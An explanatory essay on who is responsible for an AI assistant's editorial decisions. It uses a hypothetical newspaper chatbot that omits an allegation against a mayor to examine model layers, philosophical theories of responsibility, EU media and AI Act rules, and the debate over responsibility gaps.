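# Who is responsible for an editorial decision made by a trained model

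## How a trained model comes to make an editorial decision

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Companies build assistants on such models, and people now ask these assistants questions they once took to a newspaper, a library or a search engine. A four-sentence answer about a public figure has to leave out almost everything, so it requires editorial decisions. An editorial decision is a choice to select, omit, rank, word or refuse content that others will read.

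It is harder to know whom to write to about an assistant's editorial decision than about a newspaper's. Several organisations each determine part of the product, some of its habits came from training without anyone choosing them, and an outsider sees only the finished answer.

### One missing allegation

Suppose a regional newspaper puts an assistant on its website to answer readers' questions about local affairs. The newspaper did not train the model behind it, but rents one from an AI company. A reader asks what the mayor, Ruth Calder, has been accused of. The assistant describes a former aide's complaint of bullying and a quarrel over travel expenses. The county auditor had also alleged in a public report that Calder steered a road-repair contract to a firm part-owned by her brother Peter, and the newspaper itself covered the report for a week. The answer doesn't mention this allegation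 or indicate that anything has been left out.

The developer is the AI company that trains the model (EU law uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market). The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or publication, in this case the newspaper, and the user is the reader. Often one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

There are at least five possible explanations for why the contract is missing from the paragraph, one for each layer of the product. A layer is any part of the product that can change the output.

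### The layers, in the order in which they act

The process starts with training data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word or word-piece well across an enormous corpus. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. If the auditor's report came out after the developer had collected its corpus, or if the corpus held little news from Calder's county, the weights contain no information about the contract.

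Gaps in the training data are often accidental, but developers also remove material on purpose. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether filtered training data make models safer, researchers used a blocklist to remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's report that it reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's pretraining data. Usually only the developer can check whether a gap was deliberate, and even the developer may be unable to find out, because sources change through manual editing and earlier versions can become inaccessible, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data.

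The developer next tunes the model by training the same weights further, first on example answers and then on the preferences of human raters, who compare answers and mark the better one. The raters are often contractors working from the developer's guidelines. If they tended to mark down answers that repeated grave accusations against named people, the tuned model would tend to leave out the worst allegation about Ruth Calder, even though none of the raters had heard of her and nobody had written a rule about mayors. The raters might do this on their own or because the guidelines told them to. Klyman records that Meta listed defamation among the risks that this sort of tuning was meant to reduce in its Llama 2 model. Training against defamation could easily suppress true accusations along with false ones.

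Lin argues that tuning can't simply be removed to leave a neutral model, because it rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Lin adds that the model was never neutral even before tuning, because its training data had norms and omissions of its own. The developer has the guidelines and ratings used in tuning, but the habit the model learned from them may not correspond to any line in either.

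Some developers publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such a policy is weak evidence about any single answer, because models don't always follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that "our production models do not yet fully reflect" it, and in OpenAI's later tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

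All this is in place before the newspaper signs a contract. The other layers act when the reader presses enter.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The newspaper's product team wrote this one after consulting the lawyers, and it tells the model not to repeat unproven accusations of corruption. The model therefore includes the bullying complaint and the expenses quarrel but leaves out the contract. The reader cannot remove the instruction just by asking. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a "chain of command" in which its own instructions come first, then those of the "developer" (the business building on the model, i.e. the deployer), then the user's. Many of OpenAI's instructions are only defaults that others may change, so the newspaper has real discretion.

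Users rarely see a model's system prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. For five of Anthropic's Claude models, they compared the published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up about a third of the published words but only about a tenth of the leaked ones, most of which were instructions for using tools. Nobody can confirm that the leaked files are complete or genuine, and the program that sorted the words into categories was right on only 35 of 48 test passages. Even so, someone who reads a published prompt is probably seeing only a small, and perhaps unrepresentative, part of the instructions the model receives.

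Many assistants also search for documents and give the results to the model along with the question. The newspaper's assistant searches the paper's archive. Suppose the search tool passes on five articles, and the audit story, which refers mostly to "the mayor's office" and to the brother's firm, ranks sixth. The model then works from articles that cover two scandals but not the audit. Retrieval can matter a great deal. Lin cites a test in which it raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%, with no change to the model. The deployer picks the archive and the search tool and can log what the search returned. The reader sees at most a list of the sources used, which leaves out the audit story.

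The process is also partly random. A model produces probabilities for the next word, and a separate procedure, which the developer or the deployer sets, picks a word from them. If someone asks about Ruth Calder ten times, the model might mention the contract in seven answers, so a screenshot of one answer without it is weak evidence of any rule to leave it out.

The last component is the filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces what goes into or comes out of the model. Filters can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce the name David Mayer or one of a handful of others. An Ars Technica article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, traced this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output before it reached the user. One of the other names was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison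 for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. According to TechSpot, Hood threatened to sue in 2023 and OpenAI eventually put a filter on his name. Willison (2024) pointed out that the block affected only the consumer app. It would not have applied to a newspaper that paid to use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

The reason for the block was in dispute. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, of claiming to know the reason when others could only guess. Edwards answered in the comments that the filter went back to April 2023 and the settlement with Hood.

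ChatGPT's filter visibly damaged the output, but another filter could remove text without leaving a sign. In the Calder example, Peter Calder has complained to the AI company and his name is on a list. A filter that deletes any sentence containing a listed name could remove what the model wrote about him and leave a paragraph that still reads well.

These layers can also work together. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Its refusals come partly from its weights and partly from filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite answers. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, outside researchers could alter the refusals that came from them. Where the weights are secret, Lin calls the boundary between the layers "empirically opaque", and outsiders have only imperfect methods for finding which layer is at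 work.

Even finding the layer would not show whether the decision came from a policy or a training artifact. Klyman shows that developers pursue the same kind of restriction by removing training data, by tuning the model and by putting a classifier on its output. A policy, meaning a rule about outputs that someone in the company chose, can therefore be in any layer. The same weights can also contain a training artifact, a pattern that results from training but that nobody chose, and it can produce the same paragraph about Ruth Calder as a policy would.

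### An omission or a breakdown

If the connection had dropped after the second sentence, the half-finished answer would have been a fault rather than an editorial decision, and any engineer could have said what the product should have done instead. In the Calder case, however, every component may have worked as its builders intended. The system selected two matters and presented them as the answer to a question about what the mayor stands accused of, the reader took the selection as a guide to what mattered, and somebody could have set the layer in question differently. That is enough for an editorial decision, which does not require the system to have a mind. Lin would keep words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, and "decision" here also names a function, that of selecting for readers.

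Missing training data are the awkward case. An editor who has never heard of a story has not decided to drop it. Still, a newspaper that sends no reporter to the town hall has decided something about what its readers will learn, and so has a company that offers an assistant for questions about local officials without checking whether it has the local record. The decision was about coverage, and Calder's contract fell outside it. If the auditor had published an hour before the reader asked, the label would hardly fit at all. (Press and EU law have their own, narrower definition of editorial responsibility, which turns on effective control over selection.)

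### Four questions about the same omission

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here, and people often answer one while arguing about another.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking what caused the output, which is a question of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion without any reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. A contractor who, months earlier, preferred the gentler of two answers about another politician is in much the same position towards Ruth Calder.

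Asking who is responsible can also mean asking whose choice the output expresses. Philosophers discuss this as attributability. Gary Watson argued in 1996 that conduct is attributable to people when it comes from their own values and so shows something about what they stand for. He distinguished this from accountability, which involves making demands of people and treating them adversely when they fail to meet them, and so raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. The lawyers' line in the system prompt expresses the newspaper's judgement that avoiding a lawsuit matters more than a complete answer. The search tool's ranking of the audit story in sixth place doesn't express anyone's judgement about Calder. Ratings that rewarded caution fall somewhere between, because the developer may well have wanted caution in general without ever wanting this result.

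Answerability concerns who must give reasons for a decision. Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that being morally responsible for something just means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. People can't be asked to justify being short, for example, though they may be able to explain it. Smith's test covers much more than deliberate acts, because what people fail to notice also tends to reflect what they think is important. By that test, one could ask a developer to justify trying out its model on presidents but never on mayors.

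Smith was replying to Shoemaker (2011), who argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that the three words in the title stand for distinct kinds of responsibility. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects on her, but that it would be pointless to ask for her reasons. Smith answers that the mother does have reasons, in her shared history with her son, but admits to seeing no rational way to settle who is right about such cases. The dispute probably matters less for companies, which have memos and test reports rather than feelings. For editorial decisions, it matters more that answerability can come with a role. The newspaper offered the assistant under its own name, so the reader can properly ask the newspaper about the missing contract even if the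 cause lies in the developer's tuning. This notion of answerability is wider than Smith's, since the newspaper would be answering for a judgement it did not make.

Liability concerns who must stop, repair or pay, and the law can impose it with or without fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, treats liability and answerability as separate dimensions of responsibility and uses this to explain why criminal law distinguishes offences from defences. A defendant may have to answer for an act but escape liability if the answer is good enough. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin mentions, a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

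The four questions can have four different answers. Perhaps the contractors' ratings caused the omission, the preference for caution was the developer's, and the newspaper's editor has to reply to the reader's letter. There may be no legal liability, since a reader who failed to learn about a road contract may well have no claim against anyone.

### Control and knowledge

A person is usually thought to deserve blame only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John had control over pressing the button, but if he thought it was a light switch, he didn't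 know what it would do, and he seems to have an excuse.

Most philosophers think ignorance is no excuse if it was the person's own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. They place the blame at that earlier moment, a step that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls "tracing". On a strict view, blame must trace back to an act that the person consciously believed was wrong at the time. Its defenders accept that blame will then be much rarer than we suppose. This view would excuse nearly everything AI companies do, since few people can have drafted a rating guideline believing that they were doing wrong. Less strict views also count what a person knew without having it in mind, or could have known.

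A second disagreement bears more directly on Ruth Calder's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether John must have foreseen that Mary might break an arm, or only that somebody might get hurt. No developer could foresee that one answer would leave out one road contract, but it was easy to foresee that a preference for caution would keep some true and important facts from some readers. Developers measure something close to this, and Klyman quotes Anthropic's account of testing Claude 3 for refusals of harmless requests. The developer meets the knowledge condition if general foresight is enough, but almost nobody in the chain ever will if foresight has to be specific.

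It is no easier to say who controls the decision. The developer controls the weights. The newspaper controls the system prompt, the archive and whether to run an assistant at all, but it cannot inspect the training. A contractor controls only individual ratings, and the reader only the wording of a question. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, conclude that developers, institutions (including news organisations), users and societies share responsibility for AI outputs according to the influence each has, and they insist that sharing it does not reduce it. That seems right as a starting point, but it gives no rule for cases where some people have the influence and others have the knowledge. The newspaper's reporters knew all about the road contract but could not change the weights, and the engineers who could change them had never heard of Ruth Calder.

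## What editorial responsibility means in press and EU law

In Ruth Calder's case, nobody clearly holds what European media law calls editorial responsibility. Article 2(8) of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), which protects media from political and commercial interference, defines this as exercising "effective control" over both the selection of programmes or press publications and their organisation, in order to provide a media service. The definition applies whether or not national law holds anyone liable for that service.

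### Control over an answer and control over a habit

Article 2 does not define "effective". An editor can cut a paragraph from an article or hold the piece back. The answer about Calder reaches the reader within seconds, and nobody at the newspaper or the AI company edits it or holds it back first. A company can tightly control some answers, as OpenAI did with the David Mayer filter, but such a filter reacts to a string of letters in a text that no employee has read.

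Companies have more control over a model's general tendencies. The developer can rewrite its guidelines, retrain the model and measure the result. OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec suggest that this control is real but incomplete. It may still be effective, since human editors miss things too. The newspaper has less control, which it exercises through the system prompt and the archive.

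The next element, selection, fits a model badly because the definition refers to selecting programmes or press publications. The Media Freedom Act defines a programme as an item in a schedule or catalogue. For press publications, it uses the definition in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which describes a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing. The newspaper selects at this level when it decides which articles go into the archive, but the choice to mention the bullying complaint and leave out the road contract is made within a single paragraph. Newspaper editors make such choices all day, and the law hardly needs to mention them because whoever controls a newspaper also controls its sentences. At the newspaper with the assistant, however, the editor controls the archive but a model produces the sentences.

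Editorial responsibility requires control over both the selection of material and its organisation, meaning how it is arranged. The newspaper decides where the assistant appears on its site, but the model determines the order of the accusations in an answer. Similarly, according to Recital 11 of the Act, large online platforms often organise content by algorithm but generally do not exercise editorial responsibility over the content to which they give access. A platform that does exercise editorial control over one section of its service can be a media service provider for that section. The comparison between an AI company and a platform is weak, because a platform arranges other people's posts, whereas the model composes the text that the reader sees.

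The definition also requires a media service, meaning one where the principal purpose of the service, or of a separable section of it, is to provide programmes or press publications to the general public. Recital 9 excludes services for which such content is incidental. A general assistant that also writes code and wedding speeches is therefore probably excluded, however many people use it for news, while a newspaper is already covered. So someone can have editorial responsibility for a model that regularly leaves out grave accusations when it runs on a newspaper's website, even if no one does when it runs in the developer's own app.

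While the Act was still a proposal, Ó Fathaigh, Seipp and van Drunen (2023) argued that its narrow definition, based on types of service, appears to conflict with European and international human rights law, which takes a functional approach to what counts as media. A functional test would at least require considering what an AI company does for people who get their news from its assistant, whereas the service test will usually exclude the company before its degree of control is considered.

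Editorial responsibility does not depend on liability, so a company can have it even if no court would make the company pay.

On this reading, neither company has editorial responsibility for the single answer about Calder. The newspaper has editorial responsibility for the publication in which the answer appeared. The AI company has considerable control over the model's tendencies, but usually not for the purpose of providing a media service.

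A company may have reasons to want the status of media service provider as well as to avoid it. Article 4(2) of the European Media Freedom Act forbids member states to interfere in the editorial policies and decisions of media service providers. In *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, the law firm Taylor Wessing describes editorial control over AI-assisted content as a way to claim full legal responsibility and gain the Act's protection. Article 18 also gives media outlets some safeguards when very large platforms moderate their content. To qualify, an outlet must declare that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality for media service providers* (2026), the safeguards then cover its AI-generated articles too.

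### When AI-written text needs a label

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "editorial responsibility", but for a different purpose. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from an exemption for law enforcement, a deployer can leave out the label only if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

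The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) define the deployer, who has this duty, as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how to use it. A deployer does not need technical control over the system's operation, so lack of access to the weights would not excuse the newspaper. Its journalists are not separate deployers when they use the system on the newspaper's instructions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

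Points 133 to 138 concern the exception for reviewed text. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, exercises control in practice. That entity needs the authority "to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text", on grounds such as the accuracy of the information or the trustworthiness of the sources.

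Spell-checks, automated reviews and an editor's cursory approval all fall short of this standard. Having an editorial policy isn't enough either, because the standard includes the words "in practice". A newspaper may have an excellent policy on accusations of corruption without anybody having considered whether a particular text is right. One of the European Commission's examples of failure is a set of AI-generated articles that another AI system reviews and edits before a human editor checks the grammar.

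If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after the editor has approved it, the result counts as AI-generated again, and any substantive change voids the exception. Suppose an editor approves a summary of the audit story and an AI tool then shortens it for phones, dropping the fact that Peter Calder part-owned the road firm. Because the editor never approved the shortened version, the newspaper must have someone review it or label it.

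Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The identity and contact details of the person, organisation or role should be public and easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions or a printed colophon.

This does not fit easily with the Media Freedom Act, under which editorial responsibility exists regardless of liability. The European Commission wants the term in the AI Act interpreted in line with media law, but treats it as a distinct concept that can also apply to deployers outside the media if they assume the responsibility. Its examples include a research centre with a blog and a public agency that issues safety warnings. This rule is probably workable for published text, because a reader can find out whom to ask about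 a mistake without first knowing which layer caused it.

The rule helps less with omissions. A reviewer could compare a four-sentence summary about Ruth Calder with its sources and find every sentence accurate. The reviewer would notice the missing contract only if they knew the story or looked for gaps. The guidelines do call for relevant knowledge, but they set accuracy as the minimum and do not mention completeness. A label would not help the reader much either, since it discloses only that AI generated the text.

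### A summary, a news site and a private answer

Responsibility is easy to assign when a newspaper has reviewed an AI-generated summary. In one of the European Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label if nobody has reviewed it, but not if the editor-in-chief has exercised editorial control and the publisher holds editorial responsibility. The newspaper would also have editorial responsibility under the Media Freedom Act, because it chose the article and decided where to put it. If the summary leaves out an important accusation, the publisher is responsible for the omission even if a training artifact caused it.

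Suppose a website publishes fifty AI-written articles a day on EU policy and nobody reads them first. Under the AI Act, the operator must label them. It is less clear whether the operator has editorial responsibility under the Media Freedom Act. The operator picked the topics, the sources and the layout, and can take down any article. It seems better to treat the choice of topics and sources, together with the decision to leave the system running, as control over selection. The wording leaves room for doubt, because the definition requires the exercise of control, and someone who never looks at the articles arguably exercises none over what they contain. However, that reading would reward operators for not checking what they publish.

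The operator could not truthfully make the declaration that Article 18 requires, because nobody reviews the articles. Labelling the articles would not protect the operator from other legal claims. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with Article 50, states that labelling does not exempt signatories from other laws.

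The assistant's answer about Calder falls outside Article 50(4) because it is not published. Under the guidelines, text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people could read it, at once or one after another. The European Commission's examples of unpublished text include a chatbot's news summary that is available only to the user who asked for it. A separate rule, Article 50(1), requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider does not need an editor to comply with that rule. If the newspaper saved the answer and showed it to everyone who opened its page on the mayor, the answer would need either a label or an editor.

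The distinction is sensible for a single answer, which has one reader, but it works less well for a pattern across many answers. If ten thousand residents ask about the mayor in the week before an election and most of the answers omit the road contract, the omission may reach more people than the newspaper's front page. Yet nobody has published anything in the sense of Article 50(4), so nobody needs to hold editorial responsibility.

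### Is writing rules for a model editing?

There is a good case that the newspaper's product team was editing when it told the model not to repeat unproven accusations of corruption. Editors have always worked partly through rules, because the editor-in-chief of a large daily cannot read every line before it goes to press. A newsroom may well have a standing instruction about unproven accusations in its staff handbook, and moving it into a system prompt doesn't change its subject or purpose. The Media Freedom Act protects "editorial policies" alongside editorial decisions.

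But people who read a handbook can ask questions about it. A reporter who had read the rule would probably ask the news editor whether an auditor's public report counts as an unproven accusation. The assistant produces an answer without the contract, and the news editor never learns that there was a question. The Act also defines an editorial decision as one that a media service provider takes regularly, as part of its day-to-day operation. A system prompt that someone wrote in March and nobody has opened since fits that description poorly, and an AI company's guidelines for its raters fit it even worse.

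Rules for a model are therefore best described as editorial policy. The people who write them have some control over the model's tendencies and can properly be asked to justify the rules. But they do not have editorial control over any particular text, and a policy alone does not satisfy the exception in Article 50(4). The position might change if the product team read a sample of answers every week and revised the prompt when it found a case like Calder's. Such regular work on what readers are told would look much more like editing, though the team would still not have reviewed most of the answers.

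### The journalists' unions and the paperwork

A newspaper that relies on the exception may have to show that someone did the review. Measure 5.3 of the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025), written by independent experts, would have required deployers to keep "minimal documentation" identifying who held editorial responsibility and describing the staff and procedures for review. They would also have had to record the date of each approval and a reference to the final version, such as a file name or web address.

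In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that this would interfere with constitutionally protected press freedom. They argued that law and press ethics already govern editorial control in their countries, and that requiring new paperwork for a journalistic exception "opens the door to indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They also thought it would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They proposed that authorities instead presume that an outlet exercises editorial control if it already bears legal responsibility for what it publishes.

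The objection has some force. A dated log of approvals would help an authority catch a publisher that only pretends to review its texts, but it could also help a hostile government find out how a newsroom handled a particular story. A newspaper could avoid the documentation by labelling the text, though many editors would dislike doing so for an article they had checked line by line.

The drafters conceded most of this. The European Commission's *Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in March, no longer required the date or the reference to the final version, and it let media rely on their existing processes. Under Commitment 4 of the final code, published on 10 June, media service providers already subject to editorial standards and to regulation or self-regulation can use the exception by applying their existing procedures. Other signatories must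 have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the measures and staff for review, but even they need not document individual reviews. The code also states that nothing in the commitment may affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

The unions did not explicitly get their presumption. The exception still depends on review or editorial control, though newspapers can follow their own professional procedures for it. The drawback of this concession is that there may be no record to show a reader or the supervising authority whether anyone at the newspaper read a summary before it appeared.

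The code has separate sections for providers and deployers. In *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), the European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks and tools for detecting them. News outlets such as Delfi and 15min signed the section for deployers, which contains the commitment on editorial responsibility. The three AI companies did not sign that section, so they have committed to helping people recognise AI-generated content but have made no commitment under this code about who is responsible for it.

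### The responsible editor

Swedish law determines in advance who answers for a newspaper. According to *Responsible editor*, guidance from PRV, the Swedish office that registers periodicals, the owner must appoint a responsible editor and notify the office of the name. The editor must be a human being, at least 18 years old, resident in Sweden and neither bankrupt nor under trusteeship. The owner can take the job. The editor has the legal power to decide what the periodical contains, and nothing may appear in it against the editor's will.

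Under Swedish media law, only the responsible editor is normally liable for offences committed through a publication. The article *Publications based on crimes* calls this the principle of sole responsibility. If a reporter gets a story wrong and a sub-editor makes it worse, a court does not have to divide the blame between them.

The AI Act's exception is looser than Swedish law. A company can hold editorial responsibility, and the public contact may be a function rather than a named person. A reader might therefore find only an editorial board's address, whereas in Sweden they would find an editor's name. But the AI Act requires somebody to have examined the text or exercised control over it, while a Swedish editor is responsible because they hold the post.

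Under either system, someone can stop a newspaper's AI summary before it appears, but nobody can do the same for each private answer an assistant gives. Proposals to name a responsible person for a model must account for this difference, because someone who approves a system but cannot stop its answers could easily become a scapegoat. The Swedish editor's liability is easier to defend because the law also gives the editor a veto.

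## Three ways blame goes astray: responsibility gaps, moral crumple zones and agency laundering

Suppose the missing road contract becomes a scandal after Ruth Calder wins re-election. There may be nobody to blame, because no one who worked on the assistant had enough control or knowledge to deserve it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Residents may instead blame the wrong person, such as an editor who approved the assistant in March but could not have stopped the answer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this position its name. Or the newspaper may blame the machine, telling readers that the AI writes its own answers without mentioning the system prompt. That would be agency laundering, which means using a technology to obscure one's own part in a decision and so avoid answering for it.

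The difference between a responsibility gap and agency laundering matters because people should stop looking for a culprit if the gap is real, but look harder if the newspaper is laundering its agency.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create more and more cases in which it would be unjust to hold any human responsible. Matthias had worked as a programmer, and the argument depends largely on what programmers can know about the machines they build.

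Matthias starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control and knowledge. The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. In his example, people who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

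Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that keeps adapting to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had been changing its own settings since it went into operation. Reading the program would not have helped either. The makers of a neural network can test it, but they can't look up in its weights what information it contains or, as Matthias points out, lacks. And a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn.

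Matthias argues that human supervision, which might restore control, is often impossible or too expensive. One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias also claims that we can't give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. So we will keep using machines that nobody controls well enough to deserve blame for what they do.

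The argument only partly fits a newspaper's assistant. Matthias's lift keeps learning from its passengers, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the developer can test the same model that readers will use. The point about unreadable weights still applies, because an engineer cannot tell from the weights that the model tends to avoid accusations of corruption, or that it was never trained on the county auditor's report. The point about supervision also applies, since nobody checks an answer before the reader sees it. But the claim that we can't do without the machine is hard to believe here, because the newspaper could offer readers a search box instead.

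### Doubts about the gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, disputes the premise about control. Its main example is a driver who has epilepsy, knows that a seizure could cause an accident, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control over the steering wheel at that moment, but choosing to take the risk is enough to make them a candidate for blame. On this view, the same goes for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, because anyone can foresee that such a weapon may kill civilians, even if nobody can foresee when. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

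Matthias anticipates a version of this reply. In a footnote, he says that a statistical guarantee, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, does not settle who is responsible for an error. This is persuasive for a single error, such as one stranded executive, but less so for a pattern of editorial decisions. If a model leaves out the gravest allegation in a third of its answers about local officials, the developer can measure that rate, change it and answer for it. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings about their dangers. That is a large concession, because much of the complaint against an AI company would be about what it chose to sell and how it described the product.

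Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out an experimental vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could neither control nor predict what it did, but she is to blame because she was careless. People who use an autonomous machine recklessly or maliciously are also to blame, so any gaps must be in cases where everyone took due care. Königs challenges believers in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if it led an autonomous one to do so.

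The Calder omission is a difficult case to meet this challenge with. Suppose the developer had tested the model on hundreds of questions about local officials and corrected the omissions it found, and the newspaper had tested its archive search and read a sample of answers every week. If the answer still left out the contract, probably nobody would be to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a careful newsroom misses a story. If the companies did none of this, they were careless, and there is no responsibility gap.

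According to *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, Himmelreich (2019) offers a rival definition, under which there is a gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human we imagine. A journalist who had read the audit and left it out would have a lot to explain, whereas one who had been given five other articles and ten seconds would not.

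Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *Responsibility Gaps* describes one way this might work. Even where nobody deserves blame, somebody may still be able to give reasons, and this answerability can close an apparent gap in accountability. The overview also warns that an explanation may not satisfy someone who wants redress for a serious harm. For a missing allegation, though, an explanation and a prompt correction are most of what a reader could reasonably want.

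Tigard also notes that the most pessimistic writers want to scale back AI drastically or stop it. They accept that the responsibility gap exists but reject Matthias's claim that we have no choice about using the machines. A local newspaper is well placed to follow their advice.

Königs also argues that we need not worry much about gaps even if they exist. The handbook chapter argues similarly that blame is not always necessary for prevention, since a programmer may be able to repair the system without anyone being punished. This assumes that somebody has noticed the fault and wants to repair it. People notice when a car hits a cyclist, but they usually don't notice when an answer leaves out a road contract, and a company that fears defamation suits may prefer that more cautious answer. Having no one to blame for an editorial decision would therefore be more worrying than Königs and the handbook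 chapter suggest.

### Many hands, and the company as a whole

In many disputes, the trouble is that too many people are responsible, each to a small degree. Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. *Responsibility Gaps* quotes him as saying that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" when so many people contribute to an outcome. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Elish reports that she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it.

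Philosophers disagree about when a case of many hands becomes a responsibility gap. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The handbook chapter treats this as a case of many hands, in which several people were responsible and it is hard to find out who was responsible for what. Philip Pettit treats it as a possible gap. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, as *Responsibility Gaps* recounts, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. The two sides agree on the facts but not on whether the individual shares add up to as much responsibility as the disaster seems to call for. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current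 concept defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

The Calder omission looks more like a case of many hands. A lawyer asked for a cautious line in the system prompt, someone at the AI company wrote guidelines that rewarded caution, and an engineer set the search tool to return five articles. Each of them could explain their own part. This is better than a true gap, in which no one would be responsible, because good records can show who did what.

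Sometimes, though, nobody would be to blame even if the records were perfect. Pettit's example, which *Responsibility Gaps* also retells, is a committee of three voting on a pay cut, but the same thing could happen when an AI company decides whether to release a model. Suppose three people vote separately on whether the model is accurate enough, whether it is safe enough and whether it covers nearly everything important, and the company will release it only if each point wins a majority. Anna doubts its accuracy, Ben its safety and Carla its completeness, and each is satisfied on the other two points. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a model that all three would have held back, and each can show that they voted honestly.

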